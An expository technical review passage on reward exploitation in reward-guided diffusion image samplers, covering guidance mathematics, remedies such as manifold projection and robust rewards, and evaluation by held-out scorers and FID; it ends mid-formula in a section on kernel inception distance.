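# Comparing remedies for reward exploitation in guided diffusion: how the trade-off between reward and realism is measured

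## Reward guidance, its exploitation, and the remedies under comparison

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Reward guidance steers this process without retraining the network. At each step, the sampler adds a push in the direction that raises the score from a second network, the reward model. The score might estimate how attractive people find a picture, how well it fits a text prompt, or how likely it is to show a given species of bird. Strong guidance raises the score but tends to produce images that look wrong, and sometimes images that look fine but ignore what the user asked for. Researchers have proposed several kinds of remedy, most of which improve the images but lower the score somewhat. Weaker guidance does the same without any new method, so a remedy is useful only if it produces better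 images at the same score, or a higher score at the same image quality.

### How a diffusion model takes one step

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that most later samplers modify. During training they take a real image $x_0$, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

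The index $t$ counts noise levels, from 0 for the clean image up to $T$ for nearly pure noise (Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$). The preset number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to output a prediction of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$.

Sampling runs backwards from pure noise. Liao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *DiffRGD*, write each step in a general form with an adjustable noise level $\sigma_t$:

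1. The sampler holds a noisy state $x_t$.
2. It subtracts the predicted noise and rescales. The result is the clean estimate, a guess at the finished image: $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$.
3. It mixes some predicted noise back in to get the predicted mean, the centre of the next and slightly less noisy state: $\mu_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\,\epsilon_\theta$.
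4. It adds fresh Gaussian noise $z$: $x_{t-1} = \mu_t + \sigma_t z$.

So the sampler has a full guess at the final picture at every step, including the first. If the network were perfect, $\hat{x}_0$ would be the average of all the images that could have produced $x_t$ (Tweedie's formula). This average is blurry early in sampling, when a great many images fit the noisy state, and becomes sharp late in sampling, when only a narrow range does.

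### Adding the reward

The guided step is the ordinary step plus one term:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_t + \sigma_t z + s\,\nabla_{x_t}\, r\big(\hat{x}_0(x_t)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model and $s$ is the guidance strength. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the noisy state would most increase the reward of the clean estimate. To compute it, the sampler backpropagates through the reward model and then through the diffusion network. Setting $s = 0$ restores the original sampler.

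Guidance of this kind predates the use of reward models. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), an image classifier steered the sampler, which shifted the predicted mean by a scale factor times the gradient of the log-probability of the wanted class. The classifier was trained on noisy images, so it could judge $x_t$ directly. Almost every off-the-shelf reward model was trained only on clean images and would need retraining to do the same. *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that a clean-image network gives no meaningful guidance on noisy input, and computes the guidance on the predicted clean image instead. This is why the reward in the formula above takes $\hat{x}_0$ as its argument. Methods of this type are called "training-free guidance".

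Values of the guidance strength $s$ are not comparable across settings. In *Universal Guidance*, the strength is a function of the step, $s(t)$. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, point out that most weights in one earlier method scale with $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and also depend on the guidance network. The same strength can therefore have different effects with different reward models, so a fair comparison has to use the reward that the samples reach.

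What should guidance produce if it works perfectly? The usual answer, which Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, adopt as their starting point, is a sample from the reward-tilted distribution

$$\tilde{p}(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}$$

where $p$ is the distribution the diffusion model learned and $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts. An image the model considers nearly impossible stays nearly impossible under this target unless its reward is enormous. To hit the target exactly, the sampler would have to add the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r(x_0)} \mid x_t]$, an average over all the finished images that the current noisy state might turn into. Nobody can afford that average at every step. The practical rule averages the images first and scores the average once.

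The two quantities differ whenever the reward is nonlinear, and the literature calls the difference Jensen's gap. Suppose a noisy state is equally compatible with a dog facing left and a dog facing right. The clean estimate then resembles a double exposure of both dogs. The reward model scores this blended image, whereas the exact rule uses the scores of the two finished images.

### Why the gradient is unreliable

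Part of the problem is the input to the reward model. *Towards Accurate Guided Diffusion Sampling through Symplectic Adjoint Method* (2023) describes the one-step clean estimate as usually misaligned with the final image, especially in the early stage. *ExpertGen* (2025), a paper on face generation, similarly reports that intermediate estimates lie far from the image distribution, which makes guidance unreliable at most steps. There is no particular reason to expect a reward model trained only on photographs and finished images to rank blurry estimates sensibly.

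*Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) derives how the error grows, using a simpler mixture in which the noisy state is a fraction $t$ of image and $1-t$ of noise. If the network predicts the noise, recovering the image requires dividing by $t$, which multiplies any prediction error by $(1-t)/t$ in the clean estimate. This factor is 1 when the state is half image, 9 when it is one-tenth image, and grows without limit towards pure noise. Networks that output the clean image directly avoid the multiplication, though they still have their own prediction error. The denoising step tends to pull samples back towards realistic images, but this pull is weakest at high noise, where a noise-predicting model's clean estimates are worst.

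The reward model itself is also part of the problem, and would remain so even with a perfect clean estimate. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are tiny, patterned pixel changes that people don't notice but that drastically alter the output. Following a classifier's gradient is more or less a way to find them. Shen and colleagues argue that training on noisy images gives some protection. If a loss never exceeds $C$, averaging it over Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ limits its slope to about $0.8\,C/\sigma$, whereas the slope of the raw loss may be unlimited. A network trained only on clean images gets none of this smoothing.

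They also show the effect in pictures. They started from a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps toward "cock" or "goldfinch", using each of several classifiers without a diffusion model. The classifier trained on noisy images and a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes both produced something that resembled the bird, but an ordinary ResNet-50 image classifier did not.

Shen and colleagues explain why guidance can work even with such gradients by treating it as optimisation. Under smoothness assumptions, each late step is guaranteed to lower the guidance loss, and so raise the reward, though the loss may fluctuate early on. But the guarantee covers only the loss, and when they steered an ImageNet model towards "indigo bird", the classifier loss fell to low levels in both a failed run and a successful one. *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion*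 (2025) also warns that an estimate can be accurate in value and still have a poor gradient. A reward model's ability to rank finished images well is therefore weak evidence that it will steer well.

### Two kinds of exploitation

Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, is a rise in the target reward (the score whose gradient steers the sampler) without a matching rise in what that score is meant to measure. Published definitions differ on what they compare the reward with. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with the true objective, for which any reward model is an imperfect proxy. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses human judgement, defining reward hacking as scores going up while people judge the images worse. Dandapanthula and Boffi, writing about guidance specifically,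 define it as over-optimising the reward at the expense of fidelity to the learned distribution as the guidance scale increases. This last definition is the easiest to measure but narrower than the others, because an image can be faithful to the learned distribution and still fail to satisfy the request.

The distinction needed here comes from work on adversarial examples. Natural images are thought to occupy a thin, curved set, called the "manifold", within the space of all possible pixel arrays. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) separates ordinary adversarial examples, which leave the manifold, from on-manifold ones, which remain valid images but still cause errors. The paper argues that robustness to on-manifold examples is essentially generalisation.

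Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, give the matching definition for generative models, in the setting of fine-tuning. They call the set of images that the pretrained model can generate $\mathcal{M}_0$, and say that a modified model drifts if any of its outputs fall outside $\mathcal{M}_0$. Taken literally, this test for drift is too strict, because a smooth invertible map from Gaussian noise gives every image some probability. In practice, "off-manifold" has to mean "in a region where the pretrained model would almost never generate images". The geometry is still useful because it splits any small displacement of an image into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. Han and colleagues prove that a small enough update with a nonzero perpendicular part leaves the manifold.

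Off-manifold exploitation is the perpendicular kind, in which artefacts raise the score. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) attributes it to reward models that are hypersensitive to fine, high-frequency detail, so that adding texture noise raises the reward faster than changing the content of the scene. Its evidence comes from a close relative of guidance, a method that uses the reward gradient to optimise the sampler's noise. In models fine-tuned on rewards, Hong and colleagues found warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. In 202 pairs where only one image had such artefacts, HPS, a widely used model of human preference, scored the clean image higher in 108, which is close to chance.

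On-manifold exploitation produces images that are realistic but wrong. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model added people to scenes whose prompts did not mention any, and drifted towards an anime style when the prompt did not specify one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists two more failures that can be on-manifold, collapse into a narrow set of high-scoring patterns and loss of fit to the prompt. Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, which changes a model for every prompt, while guidance changes one sampling run at a time. The same kinds of failure plausibly occur under guidance, but their frequencies may differ.

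Lee and Lee similarly distinguish "catastrophic" failures, where the image collapses, from "graceful" ones, where guidance misses the target class but the image remains a believable sample. Graceful failure is not quite the same as on-manifold exploitation, because exploitation requires the reward to rise. If the sampler misses the target and the reward stays low, the guidance was merely weak.

Some cases are hard to classify as on- or off-manifold. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked for an image of a fly while optimising an aesthetic score, and an existing noise-optimisation method returned a high-scoring image with no fly in it. With a reward for darkness, the same method returned nearly black frames without the requested white cat. Whether the flyless image is off-manifold depends on the reference distribution, since the image may be ordinary among all images but very improbable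 among images of flies.

A test of whether images look real can detect only off-manifold exploitation. A metric that compares whole distributions can detect a mass drift towards anime, but it would register the same drift if the user wanted anime. Han and colleagues observe that drift is easy to see when the reward checks only whether the text in an image is correct, because the rest of the picture can degrade, whereas a reward that rates the whole image can hide it.

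### The remedies, by where they intervene

The remedies differ in which part of the guided step they change.

- On the gradient: manifold projection removes the part of the guidance update that appears to lead away from realistic images, as a method called MPGD does with the help of an autoencoder.
- On the step: a shell constraint keeps each guided step at the distance from the predicted mean that Gaussian noise would have, which is the approach of DSG and, with a modified radius, of DiffRGD.
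- On the scorer, by training: a robust reward is a reward model or classifier trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input.
- On the scorer, by combination: a reward ensemble merges several reward models into one steering signal.
- On the target distribution: a drift penalty subtracts from the reward a term that grows as the output departs from what the unguided model would have produced, and MIRA is an example.
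- On the sampler: corrected sampling changes the procedure so that its output lies closer to the reward-tilted distribution, for instance by damping the reward early on or by drawing several samples and keeping the best.

This grouping suggests roughly which kind of exploitation each remedy could limit. Projection and shells do not change which images the reward model scores highly. If it gives higher scores to pictures with people in them, a perfect projection will still produce realistic pictures with people in them. Robust rewards target adversarial gradients, so they too seem aimed mainly at artefacts. An ensemble can dilute a quirk of either kind that only one member has, but not a fault that all members share. A drift penalty resists movement in every direction, including along the manifold, so it could in principle limit both kinds of exploitation, but it would also resist the changes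 the user wants.

### The question for each remedy

Every comparison involves a trade-off between the target reward that the samples reach and how realistic they look. Liao and colleagues describe this trade-off for unconstrained guidance, where too large a step takes the sample off the manifold and too small a step gives too little control. A remedy typically shrinks or redirects the guidance step, so it usually lowers the reward and improves realism, but so does reducing the guidance strength $s$. Better realism and somewhat lower reward than a strongly guided baseline are therefore weak evidence for a remedy, because the baseline might reach the same or a better combination of the two at a lower strength.

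*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) examined a common safeguard against exploitation, a KL penalty that discourages the model from moving away from its starting distribution during fine-tuning. The penalty mostly slowed optimization, and runs with and without it showed similar hacking when they reached comparable reward. The penalty would therefore look like a remedy if runs were compared after a fixed number of training steps rather than at equal reward.

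There is some reason to think that a remedy for guidance could do better than lowering the reward scale. Dandapanthula and Boffi show, in a Gaussian setting they can solve exactly, that a smaller reward scale does not recover the correct tilted distribution. This does not show that any particular remedy gives more realism at the same reward, because a method can miss the correct distribution without offering a worse trade-off between reward and realism. Only experiments that compare a remedy with a smaller reward scale at equal reward can settle that question.

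Even a clear win on that test would not address on-manifold exploitation, because the unrequested pedestrian raises the target reward without reducing realism. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* found signs of the problem with a separate preference score, which rose with the target reward early in training but later stalled or fell.

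## Measuring reward with scorers that did not steer the sampler

The separate preference score in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* comes from a held-out scorer, a reward model or classifier that scores the sampler's finished images but plays no part in steering it. If guidance raises the target reward a lot but barely changes the score from a good held-out scorer, the sampler has probably exploited its own reward model. If both scores rise, exploitation is less likely, but how much less depends on how independent the two scorers are, and most scorers in common use are closely related.

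An evaluator generates one set of images with guidance and one without, using the same prompts and starting noise. The evaluator then scores the finished images in both sets with the target reward and the held-out scorer, and reports the gain in each score. Rewards logged during sampling can't replace these scores because they are computed on estimates of the clean image, not on the finished images.

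### The held-out gap

Scorers use different scales, so a gain of 0.05 on one may be larger than a gain of 0.3 on another. Dividing each gain by that scorer's spread on unguided images puts them in common units:

$$G_r = \frac{\bar r_{\text{guided}} - \bar r_{\text{unguided}}}{s_r}, \qquad G_h = \frac{\bar h_{\text{guided}} - \bar h_{\text{unguided}}}{s_h}, \qquad \text{held-out gap} = G_r - G_h$$

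Here $r$ is the target reward, $h$ is the held-out score, bars denote averages, and $s_r$ and $s_h$ are standard deviations over unguided images. The standard deviations should come from images of the same prompt, because some prompts score higher than others whatever the image looks like, and pooling all prompts inflates the spread and makes every gain look smaller.

All the numbers in this example are invented:

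| Invented setting | Target reward | Held-out score | $G_r$ | $G_h$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.28 (spread 0.02) | 0.20 (spread 0.50) | – | – | – |
| Strong guidance | 0.34 | 0.45 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Strong guidance with a remedy | 0.32 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weaker guidance, no remedy | 0.32 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In this example, the remedy does no better than turning the guidance down. Both cut the gap from 2.5 to 1.0 and raise the held-out score by the same amount.

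Even a perfect sampler should show some gap between the standardised gains on the steering reward $r$ and a held-out scorer $h$, because the two measure slightly different things and raising one should raise the other by less. Suppose $r$ and $h$ are jointly Gaussian over unguided images, with standard deviations $s_r$ and $s_h$ and correlation $c$. Sampling exactly from the reward-tilted distribution with weight $\lambda$ then raises the mean of $r$ by $\lambda s_r^2$ and the mean of $h$ by $\lambda c\, s_r s_h$. The standardised gains are $G_r = \lambda s_r$ and $G_h = c\,G_r$, so in this model the gap should be compared with $(1-c)\,G_r$ rather than zero.

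If $c$ is 0.6 in the invented example, the expected rise in the held-out score under strong guidance is 1.8 standard deviations, but the actual rise is 0.5. Under weaker guidance (the last row), the expected rise is 1.2 and the actual rise is 1.0. Most of the gap under weaker guidance is therefore harmless, while about half of the gap under strong guidance is not.

The Gaussian assumption becomes less reliable as the gains get larger. A more direct reference comes from generating many unguided images per prompt, keeping the one with the highest target reward, and measuring its held-out score. Because the image is unguided, gradient-made artefacts cannot have contributed to the gap between its target and held-out scores. For a roughly Gaussian reward, the best of 100 images sits about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which is enough to match moderate guidance but perhaps not strong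 guidance. Small samples also make the gap less precise. With 50 independent images on each side, a standardised gain has a random error of about 0.2.

### Circular evaluation and its weaker form

In circular evaluation, the same network steers the sampler and judges the result, so the held-out gap is zero by construction, however bad the images are. Lee and Lee name two cases in a survey of 17 guidance papers. FreeDoM, an early gradient-guidance method, uses the same networks for its steering loss and its evaluation distance, and MPGD uses one face-recognition network, ArcFace, both to steer and to judge faces.

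Using a different network doesn't fully solve the problem. Lee and Lee describe a "shared vulnerability", where the steering and judging networks have similar biases in their internal features, so both may miss the same artefacts. This weaker form of circularity matters a lot in text-to-image work because the popular scorers have so much in common. *ReNO* (2024), which optimises a generator's starting noise, lists the backbones of its four scorers, and *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes where the training data came from.

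| Scorer | Backbone | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP, ViT-H/14 | Over 500,000 choices between generated images, made by users of a web app |
| HPSv2 | CLIP, ViT-H/14 | Annotators' rankings of images from ten generators, for prompts adapted from the DiffusionDB collection |
| ImageReward | BLIP | Annotators' ratings and rankings of images for DiffusionDB prompts |
| CLIPScore (in *ReNO*) | CLIP, ViT-H/14 | Matching images with text; no human preferences |

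PickScore, HPSv2 and this version of CLIPScore are poor checks on one another because they all start from the same kind of image encoder, the ViT-H/14 size of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. If two scorers each apply a linear formula to the features $f$ of one frozen encoder, with weights $a$ and $b$, steering on the first moves the features in a direction that raises $a \cdot f$. Unless $b$ points in a quite different direction from $a$, $b \cdot f$ rises too, whether or not the picture improved. This argument applies only approximately to PickScore and HPSv2, which adjust the encoder during training. Still, two preference models with a common starting point will probably have similar weights and similar blind spots.

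Agreement between HPSv2 and PickScore is thus weak evidence that an image got better, since a real improvement and an exploit of the shared encoder would both produce that agreement. Disagreement is more informative. If the steering reward rises but the score from a closely related scorer does not, the exploit was probably specific to the steering model.

The fine-tuning paper *GRPO Guard* (2026) shows how the same scorer can be a strong check in one experiment and a weak one in another. It detects reward hacking with a "gold score" for image quality that combines HPSv2 with other models. Its training rewards are PickScore, the accuracy of text drawn in the image, and GenEval, which uses rules to check whether the objects in a picture have the right number, colours and positions. A model trained on counting rules has no obvious way to inflate its HPSv2 score, but a model trained on PickScore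 does, because PickScore and HPSv2 share a backbone. The paper describes hacking under PickScore as relatively minor, and to the extent that this rests on HPSv2, it could partly reflect the shared backbone.

Ideally, a held-out scorer would measure what the steering reward is supposed to measure without sharing its weights, architecture or training data. These requirements are hard to meet together because scorers built for the same purpose tend to learn from the same kinds of data. The held-out scorer also has to be excluded from tuning, since choosing the guidance strength or a remedy's settings by ImageReward score, for example, is a slower way of steering with ImageReward.

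Steering with several rewards at once leaves fewer independent scorers for evaluation. *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps* steers with a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and CLIP, which leaves none of the usual preference models for evaluation, and it evaluates on GenEval instead. GenEval is a fairly independent check on whether the image follows the prompt, but it has little to do with whether the image looks good.

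### A study in which the steering reward stayed high

*When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward* (ICML 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of a held-out gap under guidance. It uses the sampler from *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026), and the choice of sampler affects what the result means.

Ordinary guidance scores the blurry clean estimate. Meta Flow Maps trains a network that takes the noisy state $x$ at time $t$ plus a fresh noise vector $\epsilon$, and returns one possible finished image $X(\epsilon; t, x)$ in a single pass. The sampler draws $N$ such images and follows the gradient

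$$\nabla_x \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,r(X(\epsilon_i;\, t,\, x))}\right)$$

This approximates the exact rule, which scores finished images before averaging. The reward model therefore receives inputs much closer to its training images, and the blurry estimate is less likely to be the cause when steering goes wrong.

In its own ImageNet experiments, *Meta Flow Maps* conditions the model on the class "tabby cat" and steers with a prompt asking for a photograph of a tabby cat. The ICML study instead conditions the sampler on one ImageNet class and steers with a prompt that names another. Its 50 class pairs cover a range of distances between the two classes' text descriptions in CLIP's feature space. The steering reward is HPSv2.

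Steering works when the two classes are close. With the model conditioned on pandas and a prompt for a lion, a held-out image classifier puts the probability that the result is a lion at 0.81.

Past some distance this breaks down, but the steered images still score 0.34 on HPSv2, near the value for runs where the prompt matches the conditioning class. Two held-out classifiers give the prompt's class a probability of only about 0.14, and ImageReward averages −0.71, against +0.30 for matched runs. The images also lie far from both classes in the feature space of DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, so they are not convincing examples of either the requested class or the original one. This looks like the off-manifold exploitation described in the previous section. Steering with PickScore produces the same pattern.

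The reward-tilted distribution consists mostly of images that the class-conditioned model could plausibly produce. For a prompt far from the original class, correct sampling would therefore probably produce an ordinary image of that class with a mediocre HPSv2 score. The actual images scored high and resembled neither class.

The paper then adds a class-validity term, steering with $r + \lambda\pi$, where $\pi$ is a classifier-based measure of validity and $\lambda$ sets its weight (this $\lambda$ is not the reward weight above). Raising $\lambda$ preserves the class better but lowers the steering reward, along a smooth curve. The paper explicitly presents this as a trade-off rather than a fix, which seems right, since lowering the guidance strength would also preserve the class and reduce the reward. The classifier that supplies $\pi$ is also now part of the steering, so using it to evaluate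 the result would be circular.

The paper cautions that all four of its audit signals come from the same CLIP-style family of pretraining, so it treats them as proxies for the truth and describes the work as a case study under one generative setup. The shared pretraining is probably less of a problem than it seems, because it should make the scorers agree with HPSv2 when they ought not to, and here they disagreed with it. It would matter more if the audit had found no problems. The reliance on one setup is more serious. People rarely ask a model for a panda and reward it for a lion, so the study shows that a steering reward can stay near its normal value while the images fail, but not how often this happens in normal use.

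### Held-out rewards in two guidance papers

*Ψ-Sampler* (Yoon, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines a held-out reward as a metric that the sampler cannot access during generation and that is used only to test generalisation. The method keeps a population of samples, repeatedly copies the promising ones and drops the rest, and uses half its compute to find good starting noise. The three test tasks are placing objects in given boxes (50 cases), drawing a given number of objects (40 cases) and making attractive pictures of animals (45 prompts). The first two tasks have a proper pair of scorers, with one object detector or counter for steering and a different one for judging. The third steers with an aesthetic predictor and judges with ImageReward and VQAScore, which is the probability a question-answering model assigns to the image showing what the prompt describes.

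The table gives results on FLUX, a text-to-image model, for plain gradient guidance (DPS) and two population methods, TDS and the later Ψ-Sampler. The population methods use the same amount of compute, and DPS uses less.

| Task and scorer | DPS | TDS | Ψ-Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, steering detector (overlap, higher is better) | 0.166 | 0.417 | 0.467 |
| Boxes, held-out detector (overlap) | 0.215 | 0.402 | 0.471 |
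| Counting, steering counter (loss, lower is better) | 14.187 | 1.804 | 0.850 |
| Counting, held-out counter (mean error, lower is better) | 15.7 | 5.3 | 2.925 |
| Aesthetics, steering predictor | 6.139 | 6.853 | 7.012 |
| Aesthetics, ImageReward | 1.116 | 1.135 | 1.171 |
| Aesthetics, VQAScore | 0.968 | 0.970 | 0.963 |

The box task provides strong held-out evidence. Overlap is 0.050 higher for Ψ-Sampler than for TDS on the steering detector and 0.069 higher on the held-out one, so there is no sign of overfitting. However, both detectors are detection transformers, so they may share some weaknesses.

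The counting results are less clear. The steering loss is nearly the absolute counting error minus one half, so a loss of 0.850 means the steering counter's count differs from the target by at most 1.35 objects on average. The held-out counter's average error is 2.925. On a second model, SANA-Sprint, the steering loss falls to 0.027, which puts the steering counter's error at about half an object or less. The held-out counter's error is still 2.175, and its count matches the target in only 13 of 40 cases (32.5%). Some of this gap must be ordinary disagreement between two imperfect counters, since their errors already differ by at least one object under DPS on FLUX, where steering barely worked. The rest could be exploitation of the steering counter. Both counters rank the methods the same way, but the steering loss alone would make the counting problem look nearly solved.

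For aesthetics, the steering score rises by 0.87 from DPS to Ψ-Sampler, while ImageReward rises by 0.055 and VQAScore falls by 0.005. These two held-out differences are hard to distinguish from random variation. In an ablation, Yoon and colleagues changed only how Ψ-Sampler divides its compute between its two stages. When they reduced the share used on the starting noise from half to a quarter, the steering score barely changed (7.012 to 7.015), but ImageReward fell from 1.171 to 1.040. That drop is larger than the range of ImageReward across the eight methods in the main comparison (1.100 to 1.171).

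They also plot both rewards against a step size in the box task. The held-out curve follows the steering curve, and they interpret this as a sign of better samples rather than overfitting. That's reasonable, though these scores come from clean estimates taken before the main sampling stage.

Lee and Lee give an example where held-out scorers give conflicting results. They steer four image models towards painting styles using one version of CLIP (ViT-B/16), across 100 ImageNet classes. They measure the style match with another version of CLIP (ViT-B/32), and use DeiT, an ImageNet classifier, to check whether the original subject survives. For the model DiT, strengthening the guidance improves the style distance from 5.62 to 5.30 but lowers DeiT's accuracy from about 80% to 1.5%, compared with 89% without style guidance. PixelFlow reaches the lowest style distance of any model, 5.04, at an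 accuracy of 37%. By style distance alone, the strongest guidance is best. The drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the style match is fake, because accuracy measures a different property, but it does show that most of the images no longer contain a recognisable subject.

### What a held-out gain cannot show

A held-out scorer rates one image at a time, so its score does not show whether the images all look alike. In Lee and Lee's bird experiment, one classifier steers each sample towards one of 143 species and a separate classifier judges it. Under strong guidance, DiT reaches 29.6% accuracy on the judging classifier, higher than the 26.0% of a competing model, JiT-H. But in randomly drawn samples, DiT's birds repeat similar poses and framing against uniform dark backgrounds, while JiT-H's vary. Detecting this collapse requires a metric that compares whole distributions of images.

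A gain on a held-out scorer also cannot rule out a bias that it shares with the steering scorer, even when their architectures differ. Abdel Magid and colleagues used the reward gradient to optimise the starting noise of one-step generators, with prompts that did not mention race or gender, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital". With either HPS or ImageReward as the reward, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images that originally showed Black subjects as showing White subjects after optimisation. Both scorers also tend to give White subjects the highest scores in sets of images that differ only in race or gender. The experiment did not use one scorer to check the other, but it suggests that if HPS steered a sampler into changing people's race, the ImageReward score would probably rise too, and the standard check would count the change as a real improvement. This is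 on-manifold exploitation, since the resulting people can look entirely realistic.

Preference models share other tendencies, including a bias towards strongly guided images, so a higher ImageReward score after increasing the guidance does not necessarily mean that people prefer the result.

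## Measuring realism with distribution metrics

Distribution metrics compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones, so they respond to repetition, such as DiT's repetitive birds, as well as to artefacts. The most common one, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), depends heavily on the number of generated images and the choice of reference images. Under guidance, either can change which method looks better.

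### What FID computes

The evaluator passes every image through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and records 2,048 internal features per image. The features of the real images have a mean $\mu_r$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_r$, which holds the variance of each feature and how each pair of features varies together. The generated images have $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$. Then

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\big(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\,\Sigma_g\,\Sigma_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

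where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term is the squared distance between the average features. It grows when the whole output shifts in one direction, for example when guidance adds the same texture to every image.

The second term compares the spread of real and generated features. With one feature, it reduces to $(\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, the squared difference between the two standard deviations. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1 among real images and 0.5 among generated ones, the term adds 0.25 to FID, even if every generated image looks real. With many features, the term uses a matrix square root to compare both the spreads and the correlations between features.

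FID is the squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians, which is the smallest average squared distance the features would have to move to turn one Gaussian into the other. Actual features are not Gaussian, and *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes FID as a convenient Gaussian proxy for a distance between distributions. Two sets of images whose features have the same mean and covariance get an FID of zero, even if they differ in other ways.

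The result also depends on the software, because Inception-v3 needs images of a fixed size and image libraries resize them differently. The survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes earlier work showing that such details can change FID drastically. FIDs from two papers are comparable only if both used the same code, reference set and number of images.

### Why small samples inflate FID

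A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and the evaluator has to estimate all of them from the generated images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that with $d$ features and $n$ images, the bias of the usual estimate can be as large as order $d^2/n$, while its variance is only about $d/n$ when $n$ exceeds $d$. The bias usually raises the score, so even a perfect generator gets a positive FID.

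The problem is severe at the 100 to 150 images that some guidance experiments use. A covariance matrix estimated from $n$ images has rank at most $n-1$, so with 100 images the generated features have no variance in at least 1,949 of the 2,048 directions. In each of those directions, the formula adds the full variance of the real images, as if the generator produced no variety there.

As a simplified case, suppose the real features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. By direct calculation, a perfect generator would score about 3,200 with 100 images and about 3,000 with 150, although the correct score is 0. Real Inception features have smaller and less even variances, so the actual inflation is much smaller, but a method tested on 150 images would still have an unfair advantage over one tested on 100.

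A bootstrap does not reveal this bias. It repeatedly resamples the same images with replacement, recomputes FID each time, and measures the spread. The spread shows how much the score varies by chance, but every recomputed score is biased. A bootstrap sample of 100 images contains only about 63 different ones, so its covariance has an even lower rank than the original. Chen and colleagues simulated Gaussian data with 5,000 features, 100,000 samples and a true distance of 5. The usual estimate averaged 37.9 over 50 trials, about 33 too high, with a standard deviation of 0.014, so an error bar based on that spread would exclude the true value.

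They also measured the error for seven ImageNet generators, using a bias-corrected estimate from 300,000 images as the closest available value to the true FID. The usual estimate was off by 3.59 on average with 10,000 images, 1.72 with 20,000 and 0.63 with 50,000. The best ImageNet generators have an FID of around 2, so at 10,000 images the bias can be larger than the FID itself.

Using the same number of images for every method helps, but FID can still rank the methods in the wrong order. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) shows that the bias depends on the generator, so one model can beat another just because its bias is smaller. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) constructs pairs of distributions for which FID estimates from equal-sized samples usually give the wrong ranking, and proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

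This problem may be small in ordinary comparisons. Across Chen and colleagues' seven generators, the error at 10,000 images averaged 3.59, with a standard deviation of only 0.13. It could be larger for guided samples because guidance changes the spread of the output. If both sets of features are uncorrelated Gaussians, with standard deviation $a$ for the real images and $b$ for the generated ones, the bias is roughly $ab\,d^2/4n$. Because the bias is proportional to $b$, a narrow set of images receives a smaller penalty than a varied one, so small samples would slightly favour a method that collapses.

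Evaluators can remove much of the bias if they have enough images. *Effectively Unbiased FID* proposes $\text{FID}_\infty$, which relies on the main part of the bias being proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of images. In a simple version, the evaluator splits $N$ images into groups of $N/3$ and $2N/3$, then subtracts the smaller group's FID from twice the larger group's FID, which cancels the $1/n$ parts.

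Chen and colleagues' more elaborate version of this extrapolation has an average error of 0.14 at 10,000 images, about the same as $\text{FID}_\infty$ at 50,000. Another of their estimators was the most accurate at 50,000 images but was off by more than 100 at 10,000. These methods depend on the error shrinking in a regular way as $n$ grows, and there's little reason to expect such regularity with 150 images and 2,048 features.

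### Kernel distance, precision and recall, and other features

The kernel inception distance (KID), which comes from *Demystifying MMD GANs*, uses the same Inception features but compares images in pairs. For real features $x$ and generated features $y$,

$$\text{KID} = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y), \qquad k(u,v) = \Big(\frac{u \cdot v}{d} + 1\Big)^3$$

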